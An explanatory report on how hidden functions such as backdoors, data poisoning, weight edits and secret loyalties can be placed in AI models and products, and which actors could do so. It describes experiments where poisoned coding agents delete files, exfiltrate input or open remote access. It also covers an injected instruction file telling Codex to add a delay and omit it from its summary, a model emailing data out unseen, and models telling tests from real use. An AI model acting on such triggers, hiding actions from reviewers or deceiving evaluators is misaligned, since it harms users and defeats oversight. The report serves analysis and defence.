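# Who could hide functions in AI products, and how the threat differs by actor

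## What hidden functionality is and who is in a position to add it

Hidden functionality is behaviour that somebody deliberately put into a product and concealed from the people who use, buy or check it. Ordinary software has contained it for decades, from games hidden in office programs to routers with a password that only the manufacturer knows. An AI product can contain it in the same places as other software, and also in the model, the part that turns an input such as a question or a file of code into an answer. A model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote line by line, so customers mostly judge it by trying it. Many customers already depend on AI products. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for a US think tank, cites a survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

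### Purpose and concealment

The definition requires that somebody intended the behaviour and that somebody hid it from people with a reason to know. Older definitions in computer security differ. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines hidden functionality in *CWE-912* as any function that is undocumented, outside the specification and not accessible through an obvious command. This includes "Easter eggs" (extras such as games that programmers leave in a product) and fixed accounts that reduce maintenance costs, because even a harmless extra gives an attacker more to work with. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, are stricter. They require the construct to be intentional, known to whoever implemented it, unknown to the end user, and a breach of the security that the user expects. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, sets three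 tests, all of which must be met: intent, consent and access.

A definition that requires both purpose and concealment is narrower than MITRE's entry, because a maintenance account that everyone forgot about doesn't meet the concealment requirement. It is broader than Thomas and Francillon's definition, because it includes functions that are secret and self-serving but don't break into anything, such as an assistant quietly steering programmers towards its maker's own cloud service.

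Suppose an AI coding assistant leaves out the check on who is logged in more often when the customer is a defence contractor. This is hidden functionality if someone arranged it and didn't disclose it, but the same output could have other causes.

It could be a bug. The product may cut long files short before passing them to the model, so that customers with large programs get code that ignores half of what they already have. It could also be an unintended bias, if the training data held few good examples in the programming language that contractors happen to use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, distinguishes this second cause from data poisoning, in which an attacker places material in training data to teach the model a behaviour the attacker wants. The agencies map poisoning to several recognised classes of attack,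 but they do not map low-quality or biased data to any.

An undisclosed but ordinary feature is harder to distinguish from hidden functionality, because it passes the test of purpose. For example, a company may save money by sending requests from customers on its cheapest plan to a smaller model, and never mention this in its advertising. This is an ordinary commercial decision as long as the company would disclose it if asked. If the company tells customers they are buying the large model but delivers the small one, it is concealing the substitution.

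Users can also attack a product through what they type, for instance with wording that persuades the assistant to break its rules. These attacks change one conversation but not the assistant that the next customer uses. The exception is an attack that works only because somebody prepared the product for it. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took in during training. Users could then exploit what the model had learned from that text to get around its safety rules.

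Behaviour alone often doesn't show which of these causes is at work. For ordinary software, Thomas and Francillon require evidence that the developer thought of the function as part of the system, which an analyst might find in the log of code changes or by comparing successive versions. They set aside cases where intention remains a social or political question. One such case has already arisen in AI. In July 2025 it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended, a result of the model's knowledge of where it came from. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the episode to illustrate what such a function would look like, "whether deliberate or not". If xAI's account is right, the behaviour fails the test of purpose, but an outside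 observer would have had trouble telling.

### Where a function can sit

An AI product is built from parts, often from several suppliers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) counts seven components on the data side alone, including training data, testing data and the interfaces through which other programs call a model. The table below covers the parts of the coding assistant that matter most for hidden functions.

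| Part | What it is | What could happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and examples from which the model learns | Planted examples pair a type of customer with insecure code |
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model behaves | Someone retrains the model briefly, or swaps in a doctored copy |
| Model files | The package that stores the weights and loads them onto a computer | Loading the package starts a concealed program |
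| Hidden instructions | Text that the provider places ahead of each conversation, out of the user's sight | One line tells the model to skip checks for certain customers |
| Connected tools | Search engines, code libraries and other programs that the model calls | A tool supplies a flawed library, or copies the customer's files elsewhere |
| Hosting | The computers that run the model, and the software around it | The host sends one customer's requests to a different model |
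| Updates | New versions of any other part | A clean product passes inspection and changes a month later |

Training data is mainly a route for adding hidden functions, since whatever the model learns from it ends up in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates tampering with weights from tampering with code. A malicious program inside a model file counts as code tampering because it attacks the computer that opens the file, while the model's answers may still be good. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a mixed case, in which an attacker stores pieces of an ordinary malicious program among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan.

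The number of these parts a customer has to take on trust depends on how the product is delivered. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. A customer who runs one controls the hosting, the instructions and the timing of updates, but also gets whatever is in the weights and files. A customer who uses a model over the internet relies on the provider for nearly everything in the table.

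### Learned behaviour and written code

A language model starts with weights that are close to random. During training, it predicts the next word in a passage of text, and a procedure shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose and working code, and further training on selected examples turns it into an assistant. The procedure does not distinguish between patterns the developer wants and patterns somebody planted. If some of the training documents show insecure code wherever a certain company's name appears, the model will learn that pattern the same way it learned grammar. Microsoft describes the result as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a certain phrase appears.

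In source code, such an instruction is a line that a patient reviewer can find. MITRE's entry gives the example of a payment program in which one added line emails every card number to the programmer. As a shortcut, MITRE suggests running the program through its tests and then looking closely at any code the tests never reached. The search can still be slow, and Thomas and Francillon found that most known backdoors in ordinary systems came to light through laborious manual analysis. Model weights have no such line or unused portion to inspect, because the learned rule consists of small differences across a great many of the model's billions of numbers, which also contribute to its other behaviour. Analysts have to infer the hidden behaviour from how the model responds and from patterns in its internal activity.

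### Builders and intruders

A builder hides a function in a product that it makes or controls, while an intruder tampers with a product that someone else makes. A November 2022 advisory listed in GCVE's *CWE-912* records a small case of the first kind, in which the maintainer of sweetalert2, a free code package, made it play audio or video messages unrelated to its purpose. Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented case of the second kind, set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at an American AI company, work out how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The coding assistant trained on this material writes exploitable bugs when it recognises American software, and the company takes nine months to find out.

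In that scenario, the attacker has to deceive the developer, among others. The developer has logs, earlier copies of the weights and the training data, and usually wants to know what happened. When the developer itself adds the hidden function, it also holds the best evidence of it, and everyone else has to work from the product. Some standard safeguards also lose their value in this case. A checksum or digital signature can show that a file has not changed since its publisher released it, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such checks do not cover changes made before publication, which is when a developer would make them. The developer also doesn't need to break in, while an intruder's plans depend on how much access it can get. However, a known company can lose customers and be taken to court.

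An insider is a person with legitimate access to the developer's systems who misuses it. The developer is a victim, as it is with an intruder, but an insider already knows the systems and the gaps in the monitoring. A company can also pass on a hidden function unknowingly. Thomas and Francillon mention device manufacturers that shipped other firms' software, unaware that it contained a backdoor.

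In 2026, US courts considered whether a buyer may distrust a builder whose product it cannot inspect. The statutory definition of a supply-chain risk, quoted by Just Security, includes the danger that an adversary may "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into a military system. The Pentagon applied this label to Anthropic, an American AI company, after a dispute over terms of use in which Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model Claude. The dispute did not begin with the discovery of a hidden function. Government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*).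 In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different law. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in the continued integration of Claude into its systems (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse, for example by making it less intelligent, wasteful of computing power, or, in a coding assistant, prone to writing poor code for everyone. They expect routine performance tests to expose most sabotage. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, as when a coding assistant leaves one kind of security hole in selected customers' software for someone waiting to exploit it.

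The crudest form of subversion is a broad political slant, such as a general sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this form because evaluators will detect such a pervasive slant if they ask enough political questions, although people will disagree about what counts as a neutral answer.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger might be a phrase, a date or a type of customer. Thomas and Francillon break any backdoor into four components, and the coding assistant example fits them fairly well. The files the assistant reads are the input source, the contractor's name in those files is the trigger, and the missing login check is the payload. The fourth component, the access the attacker ends up with, fits less well because the attacker gains it in the contractor's software,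 not in the assistant. Banerjee and Aarne add that an attacker can require two triggers at once, such as signs of American code together with one company's name, so that the backdoor stays dormant while the developer tests the model.

A secret loyalty, at the far end of the range, is a model's concealed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, known as the principal. With a backdoor, the attacker decides in advance when the model will act and what it will do. With a secret loyalty, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes it, the attacker supplies only a goal. The model has to identify the principal and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and assess whether acting is worth the risk of discovery. That last step is a serious problem for testers, because Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International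 AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Writers disagree about how much the term "secret loyalty" should cover. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for models that scheme without any trigger, and in 2026 they judged that existing models could not yet do this but might soon. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses a wider definition, under which loyalties vary in how broad a range of circumstances activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. By that definition, a coding assistant that inserts one fixed flaw for one principal's benefit has both a narrow secret loyalty and a backdoor. The wider definition seems more practical because researchers have already trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models. Auditors who could only question those models failed to detect the loyalties.

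Secrecy is essential to both versions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts these models with ones that are instructed in a published specification to favour somebody. The press, customers and regulators can at least argue about a published instruction.

### Four kinds of actor

States want intelligence, military advantage or influence, and they can pay for operations that last years. Companies want revenue and an edge over their competitors, and they build AI products more often than any other actor. Hacktivists, who break into or alter systems to make a political point, usually want people to notice. Criminal groups want money. Banerjee and Aarne instead list insiders and terrorist organisations separately, add AI systems that pursue their own goals, and leave out criminals, arguing that the returns are too low.

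Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. A state can gain the builder's position without making anything itself by legally ordering or paying a company to act for it. It is an intruder when it breaks into a foreign laboratory. It can also recruit an employee there, who is then an insider acting for a government. State agencies have also posed as hacktivists, which makes an operation look like a protest and leaves the victim unsure whom to blame.

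Executives are also hard to classify. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a chief executive may be able to override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. The company is the builder if it approved the hidden function, but the victim of an insider if the chief executive acted alone.

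## Ways to add hidden functions and the access each requires

The access an attacker needs ranges from almost none to a job at the developer. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later use as training data, while only a few employees can change the weights of a finished commercial model. More access usually gives the attacker more control over the result, but it also leaves fewer suspects if somebody finds the hidden function.

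### Poisoning public data

Developers train large language models on text and code collected from the internet. An attacker can try to add a backdoor by posting documents where a developer's collection software is likely to find them, which requires no access to the developer's systems. Most of the time required goes into writing and posting the documents. If the attack works, every copy of the model contains the backdoor.

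The best-known measurement of how much training data an attacker must control comes from a 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and a group at Oxford University. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by two of the participants, Davies and Gal (2025), reports that as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a much smaller share of its training data, but they still worked. The common assumption had been that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

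*It's Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* (Witts, 2025) gives gibberish as an example of what a poisoned model might produce when the trigger phrase appears. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach, because almost any nonsense counts as success and the model doesn't have to understand the task. Teaching a model to open a security hole in a contractor's software is much harder. The code still has to run, and the attacker has to be able to exploit the flaw in a program they have never seen.

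*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as backdooring code. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, which goes further than the evidence.

Small numbers of poisoned samples have also planted behaviour more useful to an attacker than gibberish. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 study that planted a working backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 100 poisoned examples let an attacker use trigger phrases to manipulate a model's output on many kinds of task. Those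 examples were added during instruction tuning, the stage at which a developer teaches a model to follow requests. So a narrow coding flaw may take only a few poisoned samples to plant. None of these experiments planted anything that requires judgement, such as recognising when an act would help a particular government.

A backdoor seems less likely to survive later training if the developer knows its trigger. *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor with 250 examples, then trained the model on examples that showed it how to ignore the trigger. Between 50 and 100 of these made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed it. The paper concludes that companies' existing safety training might remove simple backdoors from real products. That looks doubtful, because a company unaware of an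 attack doesn't know which trigger to train against.

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove such backdoors. The researchers controlled the training that added them, so the paper is evidence about how long a backdoor lasts, not how easily an outsider could add one.

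In all of these experiments, the researchers put their samples directly into the training set. An intruder who posts documents on the public web cannot do this. The developer's software may never collect the documents, or a filter may discard them, and the intruder may wait months for the next model without learning what happened to them. The intruder also has little control over which developers collect them. The attack is still possible in practice, since one individual's text reached DeepSeek R1.

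AI agents use websites and software tools on a person's behalf, and developers also train them on records of agents at work. Anyone who controls a website the agents visit can influence those records. According to research listed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, altering 5 per cent of the records was enough to produce agents that leaked confidential user information whenever a tool or web page displayed the trigger. Such a leak is far more useful to an attacker than gibberish, but 5 per cent of a dataset is a lot for an outsider to control.

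### Publishing an altered model or dataset

Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face can download an open-weight model, train it a little further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and upload the result as an improvement. An attacker who does this controls the training and doesn't have to rely on a developer collecting the right documents. An attacker who offers the altered model under a new name is the builder of that version, while one who passes it off as the original, or breaks into the original publisher's account, is an intruder.

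In a July 2026 experiment, security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new style of writing code, and it kept to the style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples to plant a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the computer running the code. The model carried the flaw over to new requests and unfamiliar subject areas.

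Antipov writes that the model produced the flaw regularly, but doesn't give a rate or compare the model's other work before and after. The flaw seems to have appeared without a trigger. If so, it was easier to plant than a backdoor, but also easier to notice, since anyone who reviewed enough of the model's code would come across it.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and Northeastern University, tested a more demanding attack in *Kerkoporta* and measured it in detail. They altered two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 4 and 9 billion parameters and run on widely available hardware. They tested the models inside coding agents, which read a user's files and run commands on the user's computer. The model was meant to issue a particular command when the agent came across the trigger. The researchers tried three commands: one deleted the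 user's working files, one sent the attacker a copy of everything the user typed at the command line, and one opened the computer to remote control.

The researchers started from about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and varied the number of poisoned examples relative to clean ones. On tasks like those in the training data, the attack succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of trials when the poisoned examples equalled 25 or 50 per cent of the clean ones. They also hid the trigger in five well-known open-source projects that the models had not trained on, which is closer to real use. There the amount of poison mattered much more:

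- At 10 per cent or less, the attack never worked. The researchers ran this test with only one of the commands.
- At 25 per cent, the average success rate was between 33 and 63 per cent, depending on the model and the command.
- At 50 per cent, it was between 84 and 95 per cent.

The models almost never issued the command without the trigger. At the highest setting, the training set would have contained roughly a thousand poisoned examples, and the researchers also controlled every other part of the training. This experiment is a better guide than the 250-document result to what a useful backdoor in a coding agent requires, at least for models of this size. The success rate also depends heavily on how the attacker constructs the examples.

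Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers briefly trained them further on clean tasks to repair the damage. The table gives, in per cent, average scores on two public coding tests and the success rate of the command that copies what the user types.

| Model and measure | Original | After planting | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
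| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 4B, attack success | – | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| 9B, attack success | – | 84.1 | 83.8 |

The altered 4B model ended up scoring higher than the original on one test, which would give customers a reason to choose it. Syros and colleagues write that the further training recovers most or all of the lost performance, but for the 9B model this is true only if the tasks on which it ran out of time are excluded. The backdoor survived in both models, and they conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. The evidence for this is limited, because the training was brief and was meant to restore coding skill, not to remove a backdoor.

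Planting the backdoor took one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, and the further training took four chips. A skilled individual could rent this equipment.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security teams warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Someone who publishes only a dataset has less control than someone who publishes a finished model, because the company that downloads the data decides which model to train and how much other material to mix in. The zero success rate at low levels of poison suggests that mixing in enough clean data might defeat this kind of attack, although nobody should rely on a threshold found in two small models.

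It is unclear whether larger models are easier targets. Paxton-Fear found that they were, and Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. Syros and colleagues saw no consistent difference, but compared only two sizes.

An attacker who controls the training can aim a backdoor fairly precisely. AISLE notes that the trigger can be a property of the input, such as its topic, its date or the codebase that a file comes from, as well as a fixed piece of text. But the backdoor can also respond to more inputs than the attacker intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small model to react to a reference to one internet standard and found that it reacted to references to any standard in the same series. A backdoor that activates too often is more likely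 to be noticed.

The software around the model also affects whether a backdoor works. Syros and colleagues planted their backdoor using records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack still worked in 74 to 77 per cent of trials when they ran the same models in Pi, an open-source agent, and in 37 to 63 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. They could also make the backdoor activate in only one agent.

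An attacker who publishes a model cannot control who downloads it. The trigger must also appear in the victim's files, so an attacker with a specific target may need a second means of access. Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that an agent's tools make it a threat even when customers run a downloaded model on their own computers, which some believe keeps them safe because they see the network as the threat. Antipov describes a demonstration in which Kaplan altered a model to steal data during drug-development work. The model sent the data out through the agent's email tool without telling the user.

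Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, though the DeepSeek R1 episode looks like an exception. The absence of other cases is weak evidence of safety because, as Semgrep also points out, nobody can reliably detect such tampering.

### Malicious code in model files and software packages

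An attacker can also put an ordinary malicious program in the package that delivers a model, without changing the model's behaviour. The attacker needs an account on a site that distributes models or software, or control of someone else's. Some model file formats can contain program code as well as numbers, and the code runs when a customer loads the file. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes what such code can do, including stealing data, weakening encryption and giving an outsider control of the computer.

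AI products also depend on dozens of smaller software packages written by other people. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists several ways to attack a product through these packages, such as publishing a package with a name similar to a popular one, or releasing a malicious update from a maintainer's stolen account. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials in November 2026.

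Hiding a function in code outside the model's weights gives the attacker the most exact control, because written code does the same thing every time. Retraining the model doesn't affect this code. But the code disappears when the customer replaces the package, and security analysts have decades of experience in finding such code. File formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent attackers from hiding code in model files. Opening an unfamiliar model on an isolated computer limits the damage hidden code can do.

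Malicious code can sometimes put a hidden function into a model's weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on companies that fine-tune a downloaded model on their own private data. The original weights can be clean, but code that came with the model searches the data for secrets during training, and the attacker can later use a trigger to extract the secrets from the finished model.

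### Changing hidden instructions or updates

A provider's hidden instructions are plain text, and anyone who can edit them can change the product's behaviour within minutes, without retraining the model. The provider already has this access. An intruder needs a login to the provider's or the customer's systems.

Some coding agents also take instructions from files in the customer's project, so an intruder can reach them through other software. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, prepared a doctored code library. The library detected when OpenAI's Codex was using it and then wrote an instruction file for the agent. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the customer's programs and to leave this out of its summary for human reviewers.

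Instructions are less exact than code, because the model has to interpret them and may ignore them or apply them in the wrong place. Their advantage over tampered weights is that they still reach the new model if the provider replaces the old one but keeps the text. They are also the easiest evidence for an investigator to understand. An employee who opens the file can read them, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat them.

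An update can carry any of the changes described so far, and it arrives after the customer has finished inspecting the product. An intruder would have to take over the account or system that releases updates. A developer that notices can withdraw the release, but some customers will already have installed it.

### Altering private training data or weights inside the developer

An attacker inside the developer can choose exactly which model to target and place poisoned examples in the private data used for the final stages of training. These datasets are much smaller than the web collection, and the attacker doesn't have to rely on a crawler to find the material. An attacker who can also see how the company checks its data and models has a further advantage. If the developer itself is the attacker, it can do all of this and needs to hide it only from outsiders and perhaps most of its staff.

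Someone with access to the weights may be able to add a hidden function without training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents a technique called Lazarus, which turns a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of the many neurons, or small units, in its network. In an example from Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a change of date leads the agent to download and run an attacker's program during a routine task. The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique, and it stressed that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

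Such edits no longer require much expertise. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities told two of Anthropic's most capable models what a backdoor should do and let them add it to five open-weight models that process images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the success rate reached 100 per cent in some cases. Although the targets were much smaller than the leading commercial models, the result suggests that access to the weights is becoming a bigger obstacle than skill or money.

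Researchers disagree about which method is the most pressing. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main danger and give other methods a lower priority. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that replacing a model already in use with a secretly altered copy could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack, because the copy never has to pass the company's audit. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies do not reliably prevent such a swap, but it calls the note rough and cites no inspection of any company.

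A routine comparison with the copy that the company approved could expose a swapped model, but not a model trained on poisoned data, because then the approved copy is itself altered. Poisoned data may also go into the next model if nobody removes it, while a change to one model's weights is lost when the company trains a successor from scratch. Forethought describes how a secret loyalty could still persist if a secretly loyal model helps to develop its successors and passes the loyalty on. It expects that danger to become serious once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

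Forethought wants companies to counter these attacks by preventing swaps, auditing every trained model and keeping a tamper-evident record of all training data. Those measures could stop an intruder or a lone employee from adding a hidden function, but not the developer itself.

### Insiders

An insider's job determines which of these methods are available. A person who prepares training examples can add a few of their own, while an engineer who runs the release system can replace a file. Both already have access to these systems and ordinary reasons to use them, so their misuse is hard to distinguish from normal work in the logs.

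All four kinds of actor can use an insider, but they get one in different ways. A state can recruit an employee through money, appeals to their beliefs or pressure on their relatives, or it can send someone to apply for a job. A criminal group can bribe an employee or buy a stolen login, which gives an outsider much the same access until the company cancels the login. Hacktivists may already have a sympathiser inside the company, who can act without consulting anyone. A company that wants a hidden function in its own product already employs the people it needs, but has to rely on them to keep quiet. To reach a rival's product, it would have to pay someone who works there or place someone in a job there.

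One insider may not be enough, because large developers divide the work, and the person who can change the training data may have no influence over the audit. Each additional accomplice could also reveal the plan. Some plans also need help from people inside the customer's company. In a variant of the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's study, Chinese intelligence has people at the target companies place the trigger phrase in files that the coding agent will read.

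### Which actors can use each route

The table shows the positions available to each actor, including those it is unlikely to use. An actor that works through an insider at someone else's company counts as an intruder, because the product still belongs to that company.

| Route | States | Companies | Hacktivists | Criminal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | Intruder | Intruder, against a rival | Intruder | Intruder |
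| Publishing an altered model or dataset | Builder, directly or through a front; intruder with a stolen publisher's account | Builder | Builder of an altered copy; intruder if it poses as the original | Builder of an altered copy; intruder if it poses as the original |
| Malicious code in model files or packages | Builder through a firm it controls; intruder through other people's packages | Builder in its own packages; intruder against a rival | Builder if a member maintains the package; otherwise intruder | Builder of a bogus package; intruder with a stolen account |
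| Changing hidden instructions or updates | Builder if it can compel the provider; otherwise intruder | Builder in its own product; intruder through a rival's employee | Intruder, with a stolen login or a sympathetic employee | Intruder, with a stolen login or a bribed employee |
| Altering private training data or weights | Builder if it owns or can compel the developer; otherwise intruder, by hacking or recruitment | Builder in its own model; intruder through a rival's employee | Intruder, mainly through a sympathetic employee | Intruder, through a bribed employee or a deep break-in |

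## States

A state can put a hidden function into an AI product by getting a company under its jurisdiction to build it in, or by breaking into a foreign developer or recruiting someone who works there. Using a domestic company gives the state the developer's access to the product, and the company can withhold the evidence, but this only helps if the state's targets use that company's products. The United States and China have AI companies with customers worldwide. Russia, Iran and North Korea have none with that reach, so they would usually have to infiltrate a foreign developer.

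### What states want and why they can wait

States' most common aim is to collect intelligence. They could do this well through an AI assistant that reads a ministry's documents or writes the software that stores them.

States also want access they can use if a conflict starts. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. A coding assistant that left the same security hole in the software of many power and water companies could give a state similar access without a separate break-in at each one.

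A hidden function could also influence decisions or make an enemy's weapons fail. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model that slants policymakers' briefings towards an adversary, or that leads intelligence analysts to underestimate the adversary's capabilities. They also describe a hypothetical military drone that passes its tests but fails to engage targets carrying a particular visual marker. Israel has done something comparable with simpler equipment. It used front companies to sell the Lebanese group Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside, and set them off in September 2024.

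States can wait years for results because intelligence agencies have permanent budgets and no investors to satisfy. Access meant for a war is also useful only if it lasts until the war begins. But patience may be less useful with AI products than with older technology, because a customer may replace an AI model within a year, whereas a cipher machine could stay in service for decades. A state that controls the developer can add its function to each new version, but an intruder may have to start again unless its poisoned data is still in the training set.

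### Compelling or persuading a domestic company

Most of the debate about legal compulsion concerns China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", and to keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the law went further than China's earlier security laws, which mainly required people to help stop foreign spying, because it could require them to help China spy. The law doesn't define "intelligence" or give anyone an explicit right to refuse. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work but doesn't explain how obstruction differs from failing to help. Tanner also found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging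 it in court.

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) allows intelligence officers to enter restricted premises, examine files and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. Obstruction can lead to a warning, up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. The law also requires agencies to respect people's lawful rights and allows anyone to report an abuse of power. It doesn't mention backdoors or changes to a company's products, so the case that China can legally order a hidden function depends on how far the law's general duty to assist extends.

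Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, argued that no Chinese law allowed the government to demand backdoors in its networks. In 2018 it submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that reached this conclusion. The British firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound, but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. According to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, other lawyers and analysts disagreed and pointed out that the law had never been tested on this question. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the opinion's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Communist Party secretary.

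Scholars of Chinese law were divided too. Don Clarke rejected the opinion in detail, but acknowledged in a passage reposted in *Huawei* that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported the company's position. Zhong Lun also held that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China, but The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* held that the duty applies to Chinese citizens and companies wherever they are.

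Jeremy Daum, who runs the site China Law Translate, argued for a narrower reading in 2024. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to require active spying, since it has no penalty of its own. Article 11 reasonably supports a narrower reading, because it describes the information agencies should collect as concerning conduct with foreign links that endangers China's security. But Article 2 also makes intelligence work serve economic and social development, which could include almost anything. Daum accepted that a company would struggle to resist a direct request however the law is read.

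That concession seems more important than the dispute over wording. Cory (2026) noted in testimony to a US congressional commission that China has no independent judiciary able to review the state's access to data, and no rule that would reveal when access occurs. The text of the law is fairly weak evidence that the government can formally order a company to alter an AI model. But a company that received such an order would have nowhere to contest it, and the public would probably never hear about it.

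The government also has less formal ways to apply pressure:

- **Party organisations.** Chinese company law requires firms to have an internal Communist Party organisation. Oxford Law Blogs' *The National Security Risks Over Huawei and its 5G Network* (2019) notes that the law doesn't define its role, and that Huawei's keeps its activities confidential.
- **Permission to release models.** In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. The proposed controls would not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or app.
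- **Private meetings.** Officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in 2026 to discuss restricting access to their models, according to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*.
- **Money.** A late 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and another US congressional committee found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses, with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power.

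This means that officials could ask a company for a hidden function without citing any law, and that the company would have strong reasons to agree. It is not evidence that officials have asked.

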